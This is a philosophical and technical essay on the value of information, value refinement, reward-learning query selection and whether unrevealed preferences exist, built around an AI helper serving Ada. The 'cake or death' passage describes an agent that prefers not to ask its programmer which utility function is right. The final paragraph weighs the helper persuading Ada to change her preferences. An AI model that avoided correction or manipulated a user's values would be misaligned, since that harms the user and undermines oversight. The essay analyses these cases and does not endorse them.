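Unlike entropy, the value of information doesn't change when we add preferences that never affect action, so we don't need to identify and remove them first. If a preference adds the same expected amount to every action under each candidate, it changes E[max u] and max E[u] by the same average amount, and their difference stays the same. Splitting a candidate's probability among duplicates doesn't change the value of information either.

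The measure depends on which actions are available. If somebody offers the helper the machine that removes a star, knowing Ada's preference about the stars becomes worth 50 points, because the helper would gain 100 points by running the machine in the half of cases where she would be pleased. The helper's entropy about her preference is still one bit.

Bits do put an upper limit on value. Leaving idle preferences aside, suppose the expected score of any one action differs by at most B points between candidates. An observation that carries I bits can then be worth at most

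B × √(I × ln 2 / 2)

points. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a distribution can shift for a given relative entropy. For one look at Ada's choice of drink, B is 10 and I is 0.531, so the limit is 4.3 points, and the actual value is 4. There is no lower limit above zero, as the second morning shows.

### Free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, under certain conditions. London and Mohseni note that Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier. Let a* be the best action on present evidence. After any observation x, the agent can still choose a*, so its best action is at least as good:

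max E(u | a, x) ≥ E(u | a*, x)

where the maximum is over all actions a. Now average both sides over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities:

Σ P(x) × max E(u | a, x) ≥ Σ P(x) × E(u | a*, x) = E(u | a*)

The left side is the agent's expected value if it looks before acting, and the right side is the highest expected value it can get without looking. Looking is strictly better only if some possible observation would make another action better than a*. In the helper's case, no answer about the stars would make another action better.

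London and Mohseni list the conditions. The information must cost nothing, and the agent's choice of action must not change how likely the possible states are. The agent must also plan consistently over time, so that it expects to use what it learns as it would now want to. Finally, its prior must be proper, meaning the total probability is 1, and countably additive, meaning probabilities still add up in the normal way over an infinite list.

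The theorem can fail when other people respond to the information, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose Ada and Ben each have an old kettle and know that one of the two will break this week. If neither knows which, they may both want to promise to share the one that still works. If they both learn beforehand that Ben's will break, Ada no longer has a selfish reason to promise anything, so the public information has removed an arrangement they both wanted.

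For the helper, Ada's values are the unknown state. By the theorem, the helper should ask her about them whenever asking is free, provided that the question doesn't change her values and that the helper evaluates its future choices correctly. *cake or death* describes an agent that evaluates its future choices incorrectly. It considers two utility functions equally likely. Under one, a cake is worth 1 point and deaths are worth nothing. Under the other, each death is worth 1 point and cakes are worth nothing. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, or it can first ask its programmer which function is right.

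If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because the mixture gives them 1.5 points and the cake only 0.5. If it asks, it expects to make a cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. But it scores both results by its present mixture, which gives an average of (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 point, so it prefers not to ask.

The mistake is to judge the cake by the old mixture even when the programmer has just said that cake is right. If we score each result by the function that turns out to be true, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points, half a point more than not asking. A commenter on michaelcohen's post describes the correct method. The agent should imagine that someone has drawn a utility function at random according to its prior, and that it will be scored by that function. It then has a reason to find out which function was drawn, without needing a separate desire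 for knowledge.

### Refining one's own values

Good's theorem takes the agent's options and its way of evaluating them as given. London and Mohseni prove that, under their conditions, thinking harder about what one wants is also worthwhile.

The analysis uses a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which acts, states and consequences are all propositions. The agent gives each proposition a probability and a utility, and can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. Refinement uses a distinction the agent hadn't considered to split an act A, such as "make tea", into two parts, such as "make green tea" and "make black tea". The agent doesn't know in advance what utilities u1 and u2 it will give the two parts, but it has a probability distribution over those utilities.

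The theorem makes two main assumptions. One is that the agent's present utility for A equals the utility it expects A to have after refinement:

U(A) = E[q × u1 + (1 − q) × u2]

where q is the probability that A, if chosen, would turn out to be the first kind. An agent that expected to think better of tea after reflection would have to think better of it already. The other assumption is that the agent gives some probability to u1 and u2 being different.

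The proof is short. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is strictly greater if they differ and both weights are positive. So

E[max(u1, u2)] > E[q × u1 + (1 − q) × u2] = U(A)

An agent's best act after learning more about its values has a higher expected utility than its best act before. Suppose Ada gives tea 10 points and has never thought about different kinds. She suspects that one of two kinds would be worth 12 points to her and the other 8, but doesn't know which. If she just orders tea, she is equally likely to get either, so her expected utility is 10. If she thinks first, she can order the one worth 12.

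This result is stronger than Good's, which guarantees only that the agent won't expect to lose by learning. Good's agent may learn something that doesn't change its choice, whereas an agent that refines its best act gains because it can choose between parts of the act that it used to take as a bundle. But Ada has to be able to make that choice. If the café serves whichever pot is ready, she gains nothing from knowing that she prefers green tea. She also gains nothing from deciding how much she likes tea in a universe with an even number of stars, because she can't control the number of stars. So the theorem gives her no reason to refine preferences that can't affect what she does.

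Reflection also takes time, which can be counted as a loss of points. London and Mohseni show that if each further refinement loses the same amount and is expected to gain less than the one before, the agent should stop when the next refinement's expected gain is less than the loss. If the expected gains are 2, 1 and 0.5 points and each refinement loses 0.6, Ada should refine twice and stop, with an expected net gain of 1.8.

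Refinement can sometimes resolve inner conflicts too. Suppose Ada wants to be alert and to sleep well, and thinks coffee is better for alertness and tea for sleep. She could try to decide how much sleep an alert hour is worth. Or she could split "make coffee" into coffee at breakfast and coffee after dinner, and find that coffee at breakfast is at least as good as tea for both. She would then know what to drink without weighing her two values against each other. Such an option may not exist. The theorem shows only that she has some chance of finding one if her own beliefs allow for that possibility.

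### The arborist and the baker

In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare wild orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. After some thought and conversation, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so each can have everything they wanted.

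The paper generalizes this with John Nash's model of bargaining, in which the two sides agree on the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Refinement lets them divide each part of the orange separately, instead of only the orange as a whole. If there is some chance that they care about the parts in different proportions, both expect to do better. In the extreme case, where each cares about only one part and those parts differ, both go from getting half of what they want to getting all of it.

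The paper also considers zero-sum games, where one player's loss is always the other's gain. One player splits an action into two variants, and each variant's payoffs may be slightly higher or lower than the original's. If both players prefer the same variant, the other goes unused and both players can gain. The expected total payoff therefore rises above zero, as long as the players settle on the best equilibrium. The result doesn't apply to chess or poker, because their rules keep the game zero-sum. The paper states the result for payoff changes that are not perfectly opposed, but its proof assumes more, including that the two players' changes are not negatively correlated.

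London and Mohseni use these results to argue that refining values is more than fact-finding. In games, learning a fact can make a player worse off, because opponents respond to it, yet refinement still brings expected gains. They also distinguish their model from Cyert and DeGroot's work in the 1970s, which treats a person's values as an unknown quantity to estimate from evidence. In London and Mohseni's model, the person starts with a commitment they already endorse and makes it more specific, and may end up with options they had not considered.

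The argument shows that refinement differs from receiving information about a fixed list of options. It is less clear that the argument separates values from facts. The arborist might say that she discovered a fact about the baker and a fact about herself, namely that she had only ever wanted the seeds. The gains in the theorems come from having more options, and would be the same if somebody else had pointed out that an orange has a rind. Ada might learn which tea she prefers equally well by reflecting or by tasting both.

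### Choosing what to ask

A learner that aims to maximize the value of information should ask the questions most likely to improve its choices, even if other questions would remove more entropy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) tests a method based on this idea. In the paper's opening example, a robot that can take only four steps collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The available foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

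One could instead choose the question that reveals most about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues reject this for two reasons. Keeping track of a distribution over all policies takes too much computation, and the measure gives a close race between policies the same importance as one where a great deal is at stake. For Ada's helper, the drink and the window would again count for one bit each. Their own method repeats three steps:

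1. Draw several reward functions from the robot's current beliefs and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that should reveal most about that difference.

In one set of tests, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. It could ask a simulated expert to score 20 short clips of movement. The researchers then measured its regret:

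| How the robot chose its questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| By information about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| By expected improvement on the best clip so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| By information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies found only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Robots that chose questions to gain the most information about the whole reward function asked about every part of the corridor about equally often, and did no better than robots that chose questions at random. Robots with the new method asked first about clips near the start, then about other places as their policies improved. They found much better policies without necessarily learning the whole reward function more accurately.

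The advantage was smaller in a driving simulation, where the new method was only slightly better than information gain. On eight standard movement tasks, with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons between clips, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. It was also slower to run, taking about 40 hours for the corridor tests, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Because the answers came from a program that knew the true rewards, the tests don't show how well the method would work with people who are tired, inconsistent or unsure.

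Lindner and colleagues designed their method for one environment and acknowledge that it may not be the best for learning rewards that carry over to others. Ellis and colleagues later designed a method for that case. Bajgar and colleagues set a limit on acceptable loss, which also accounts for stakes because it lets a learner ignore mistakes too small to matter. A learner that chooses questions by bits alone, as in the film tests of Choudhury and colleagues, cannot favour questions about tastes that matter more to the user.

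A helper with a long future has to guess which choices it will face. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will offer it the machine that removes a star when it can't reach Ada. Asking her about the stars now is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points, the same as asking how she likes her window this morning.

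## Is a preference that no choice could reveal a preference at all?

Ada's answer about the stars is useful to the helper only because someone might one day offer the helper a machine that removes a star. A stronger claim is that a preference exists only if it would affect some real or imagined choice. If that is right, a model that includes every preference that could affect such a choice isn't missing any.

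Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, comes close to making this claim. He proposes that a machine designed to be good for people should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. While explaining this last principle, he considers a preference with "no effect whatsoever on any actual or hypothetical choice" and concludes that it would "probably be meaningless to say that the preference exists".

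Russell hedges this claim with "probably" and makes it only in passing. His main point is that a machine can't observe preferences directly, so it needs some connection with them, and choices provide one. He also describes choices as related, perhaps in a very complicated way, to "underlying preferences". He would not need the word "underlying" if he thought preferences were nothing more than patterns of choice.

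### Choices and dispositions

The idea has a long history in economics. Economists once explained what people buy by the satisfaction they get from it, which is hard to measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. A shopper who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee reveals a preference for tea. Samuelson required only that she be consistent and not buy coffee on another day when she could have afforded the tea. The Munich institute IEAI (2026) contrasts revealed preferences, which people act on in real life, with ideal ones. Russell's test also counts choices that nobody ever makes.

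Some philosophers define desire in a similar way, as a disposition to act. A person can have a disposition without ever acting on it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In Robert Stalnaker's well-known 1984 version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If Ada believes the left-hand tin contains tea and is disposed to open it when she makes a drink, she wants tea.

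This definition doesn't easily cover Ada's preference about the number of stars. She believes that nothing she does will affect that number, so she isn't disposed to do anything about it. To count her preference as a desire, we have to ask what she would do if she believed otherwise.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views of preferences and beliefs. Behaviourists hold that they are only constructs that re-describe what people do. Mentalists hold that they are as real as electrons, which we can't observe directly either. When Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino, both sides will say that he prefers coffee and believes the café has some, but only the mentalist thinks this describes something in Franz's mind that caused him to go.

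### How much "hypothetical" allows

Ada's preference about the stars easily passes Russell's test. If someone offered her a machine that could change the number of stars, she would use it or refuse it according to what she wants. *One-step hypothetical preferences* uses "hypothetical" in a narrow sense, for a short intervention such as a question from a friend, and even her answer to such a question would reveal her preference.

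Russell gives a broader test in the same chapter. Someone who could watch two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to be a virtual experience, could say which life they prefer or that they are indifferent. If the films show only what Ada would experience, a life in a universe with an even number of stars looks the same as one in a universe with an odd number, and she would have no reason to choose between them. If a caption gives the number, she would choose one. So the result depends on how much the films show beyond what she would experience.

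A stated wish is an unusual kind of choice, though, because when Ada says "even" she chooses only a word, which has no effect on the stars. Strictly speaking, this shows only that she would rather say "even" than "odd", perhaps because she thinks the helper would like to hear it. To infer her preference about the stars, we have to assume that she is sincere, and this treats the preference as something separate from her saying so. A behaviourist who counts stated wishes in order to keep preferences like Ada's has therefore already accepted much of the mentalist's view.

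If choices between lotteries are the only evidence, some differences between people can't be revealed. Suppose Ada has a twin who would choose as she does between any two lotteries but feels every pleasure and disappointment ten times as strongly. Their choices would never reveal this difference, because it affects only the unit of utility. A strict behaviourist has to say that the twins have exactly the same preferences.

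A preference could also stay hidden by vanishing whenever anybody tested it. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the conditions that should trigger it also remove it. Suppose Ada often lies awake hoping that the number of stars is even, but stops caring the moment anyone asks her about it or offers her a machine that would let her choose. No choice would reveal her hope, yet it would be strange to say she has none while she lies awake. A behaviourist could answer that she would choose an even number if her preference stayed as it was, but that assumes we can say what her preference is without looking at her choices.

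### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that have desires but can't act on them. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description of them as "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather". One of them might hope all morning for sun and feel disappointed when it rains. But they can't move or communicate, and Strawson adds that they aren't even disposed to try.

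If this story makes sense, wanting something can't be the same as being disposed to act. The creatures don't have to exist, because a definition of desire has to fit every possible desire. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story is a successful counterexample to the dispositional theory. Strawson himself thinks wanting is more closely connected with pleasant and unpleasant experience than with action.

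A behaviourist might reply that a Watcher would bring out the sun if it could. We say something similar about people with paralysis. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, accepts that these people have dispositions to act, because they are disposed to try but their bodies prevent them. The Watchers are not disposed to try, so the behaviourist has to imagine turning them into agents before saying what they would do.

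Strawson objects that this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. Milligan agrees, and says he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would also applaud if someone first arranged them into Milligan, but nobody would say that the heap is disposed to applaud.

The heap is an imperfect comparison because it wants nothing, while a Watcher supposedly wants sun. Perhaps we could give a Watcher arms and a voice without changing its desires. But to check this, we would have to know what the Watcher wanted before it could act. Its later choice would then be evidence of a desire it already had.

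A behaviourist can instead deny that the Watchers want anything, arguing that they enjoy sunshine and dislike rain, but that enjoying something when it comes is different from wanting it to come. This reply is consistent but hard to accept of a creature that dreads a storm for a week and is relieved when it passes by. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* reports that Döring and Eker, who defended a dispositional theory in 2017, seem to have found the Watchers a particularly bothersome counterexample.

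The story does less damage to Russell's claim, which is about humans, who can nearly always choose or speak. Whether it touches his claim at all depends on which circumstances we allow:

| What we allow | Does Ada's preference about the stars show? | Does a Watcher's desire for sun show? |
|---|---|---|
| The choices they face now, without speech | no | no |
| A question from a friend | yes | no |
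| A machine that changes the stars or the weather | yes | no |
| A new body that can act and speak | yes | yes |

### The past and the impossible

Ordinary people also have wishes they can't act on. Milligan lists wanting to fly like a bird, wanting something to have happened in the past, and wanting something to be true on a distant planet. A critic could dismiss these as idle speculation, closer to "wouldn't it be fun if…" than to real desire. Milligan concedes that some are whimsical, because the person sees no value in the thing itself and no connection between it and a good life. But being unable to act on a desire doesn't by itself make it whimsical, since someone in mourning wants the dead person back while knowing that nothing can be done.

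Even a whimsical wish can become serious when someone we care about has a stake in it. In Milligan's example, a man's closest friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man has no interest in Torter itself, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O. Similarly, Ada might care whether the number of stars is even if her brother Ben had staked his career on its being even.

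The dispositional theorist can say that all these people would act if they believed it would help. A mourner would do almost anything that she thought would bring her husband back. Milligan replies that she doesn't have this disposition now, but would acquire it if her beliefs changed. He argues that we need some limit on imaginary changes of belief. Gandhi would have tried to commit mass murder if he had come to think it desirable and believed that the right conditions had arisen, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a disposition to mass murder.

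Milligan therefore excludes changes in beliefs about what is desirable and changes in beliefs about which acts would bring it about. The case of Gandhi supports only the first exclusion. Changing his beliefs about what is desirable makes him want something different, so we can't infer what he wanted before from what he would then do. Telling the mourner that her husband could return needn't change what she wants, so her response would reveal it. According to Milligan, the philosopher Michael Smith considers it a quibble to distinguish having a disposition from being disposed to acquire one. Milligan answers that the distinction matters in ethics, because a disposition to do wrong is worse than a weakness that might lead to one.

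This dispute doesn't undermine Russell's claim, which requires only that some hypothetical choice would be different, whether or not we call that a disposition. Wishes for impossible things are harder to accommodate. Suppose someone wishes that the square root of 2 were a fraction. We can't coherently describe him choosing between a world where it is and a world where it isn't, because the first world is impossible. He can still tell us what he wishes, so the test can accommodate such wishes if it counts what people say, but not if it counts only choices between outcomes.

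### When choice misleads

The economist Amartya Sen criticised inferring preferences from choices. In a 1993 paper, he describes a dinner guest who would leave the last apple in the basket out of politeness but would take one if there were two. The guest looks inconsistent, since she chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. A behaviourist can fix this by describing the options more precisely, so that taking the last apple, which is rude, is a different option from taking one of two.

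This reply is reasonable, but we have to know that the guest cares about manners before we can describe her options correctly. If we could redescribe options however we liked, no pattern of choices would count as inconsistent under Samuelson's requirement.

Sen also argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing something because they think it right even though it makes them worse off. Suppose Ada loves tea but drinks coffee because she is boycotting the only tea company in town. The behaviourist can say that, all things considered, she prefers coffee, and this predicts what she will order. But a helper that understood her reasons would look for tea from another company, and one that recorded only the preference for coffee would not.

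The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. The behaviourist can appeal to another hypothetical choice, since Romeo would have chosen to live if he had known the truth. But this reply uses Romeo's beliefs to decide which hypothetical choice reveals his preference, so it needs some account of belief. Deriving beliefs from choices as well may not solve the problem, because Cara and Dev would choose alike whatever anyone offered them, although they disagreed about both the weather and its importance.

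Both critics give us good reason to distrust simple inferences from choice to preference, but every preference in their examples would affect some choice. The guest would take the last apple if nobody else might want it, and Ada would drink tea if the boycott ended.

### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List are closer to Russell's claim, because they argue that preferences are real. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

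Dietrich and List object that the evidence available to a science can grow. Physicists have found ways to detect particles that once seemed purely theoretical, and economists could use speech or brain measurements as well as choices. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi listed people's expressions of satisfaction, verbal or otherwise, as a second sign of how much they value something.

Dietrich and List also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, there could be more to what Ada wants than her choices, even if her choices are our only evidence of it. They think the opposite view may rest on the fallacy that whatever we can't observe doesn't exist.

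Russell's remark risks the same mistake. He has good grounds for saying that a machine that learns only from choices could never discover a preference that affects none of them, but saying that no such preference exists is a further claim.

The behaviourist has a good answer to the comparison with archaeology. We believe in ancient households because they left pots behind, and in electrons because they explain instrument readings. A preference that affected no choice would leave no evidence. So the success of other sciences gives us no reason to believe in such preferences, even if it gives us reason to believe in ordinary ones.

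I think this answer succeeds against a preference that has no effects at all, but a preference that affects no choice may still have other effects. It may keep Ada awake, make her heart beat faster when she reads about the galaxy, or make her pleased when an astronomer announces an even number. A Weather Watcher's hope for sun explains its disappointment when it rains. We could have good evidence for preferences like these without observing any choice, so a test that counts only choices is too strict.

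The dispute is partly about what the word "preference" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), different disciplines analyse preference differently, and nobody has yet produced an account that serves them all. An economist who predicts sales may use the word only for what choices reveal, but she can't conclude from that definition that Ada hopes for nothing.

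Dietrich and List also limit their argument to economics as a science that explains behaviour. They mention that the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a behaviourist reading when decision theory is used to prescribe choices. A helper does some of both, since it explains Ada's past behaviour to find out what she wants and then works out what to do for her.

### The stranger on the train

Suppose Ada does have a preference about the number of stars, and the actual number happens to match it. Her utility function gives this 100 points, but those points measure what she prefers, and getting it may not be good for her.

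In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train. She tells him her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again. Suppose she succeeds years later and he never hears of it. If getting what we want is always good for us, her success makes his life better.

Parfit found this implausible. He discusses a similar case, in which a sick stranger recovers, and rejects the theory that fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it. One alternative is to count only how a person's life feels from the inside, so that success they never hear of can't benefit them. Another is to count only desires about one's own life. A father who wants to be a good parent might then be worse off if his children's lives went badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, even if he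 never found out.

Under either alternative, an even number of stars does Ada no good if she never learns of it and it has nothing to do with her life. The second might give a different answer if she had spent twenty years trying to prove the number was even, because her life's work would then have succeeded. Someone who still thinks every fulfilled desire is a benefit can accept that the stranger's success is good for Parfit, and say this seems odd only because he never notices. I find this hard to believe, but no experiment could refute it.

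Whether a preference exists is separate from whether satisfying it benefits its holder. Parfit's wish for the stranger easily passes Russell's test, since he would presumably have written her a reference if she had asked. Yet her success doesn't seem to benefit him. The Watcher's desire for sun fails the test unless we allow very generous hypotheticals, but a sunny day seems good for the Watcher because it enjoys the sun.

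### What leaving it out requires

We could say that a preference that never affects a decision doesn't exist, that it exists but satisfying it does its holder no good, or that it exists and satisfying it makes its holder's life better. The practical argument for leaving it out holds on all three views, because it depends only on the preference never affecting a decision. In Ada's case, the stars add the same 50 points to tea and to coffee, so whichever view is right, those points make no difference to which drink the helper should make.

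Russell's stronger claim would not even justify leaving out Ada's preference about the stars, because it applies only to preferences that fail his test, and hers passes. Under the practical argument, a designer can leave her preference out as long as nobody has a machine that changes the number of stars.

As in the example of the house that has only ever had coffee, the choices that matter are the helper's. The Weather Watchers have no choices of their own, but anyone who could move the clouds would have a reason to find out what they want.

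The helper may also be able to change what Ada wants. Suppose an astronomer proves that the number of stars is odd, and the helper could persuade Ada to prefer an odd number. There is an even chance that she prefers an even number and will be disappointed. If every satisfied preference is a benefit, persuading her is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, far more than the right drink. If the number of stars does her no good either way, persuading her gains nothing. Her preference is no longer idle, because the helper can affect whether it is satisfied, and the helper can't decide whether to persuade her without settling whether satisfying it would benefit her.
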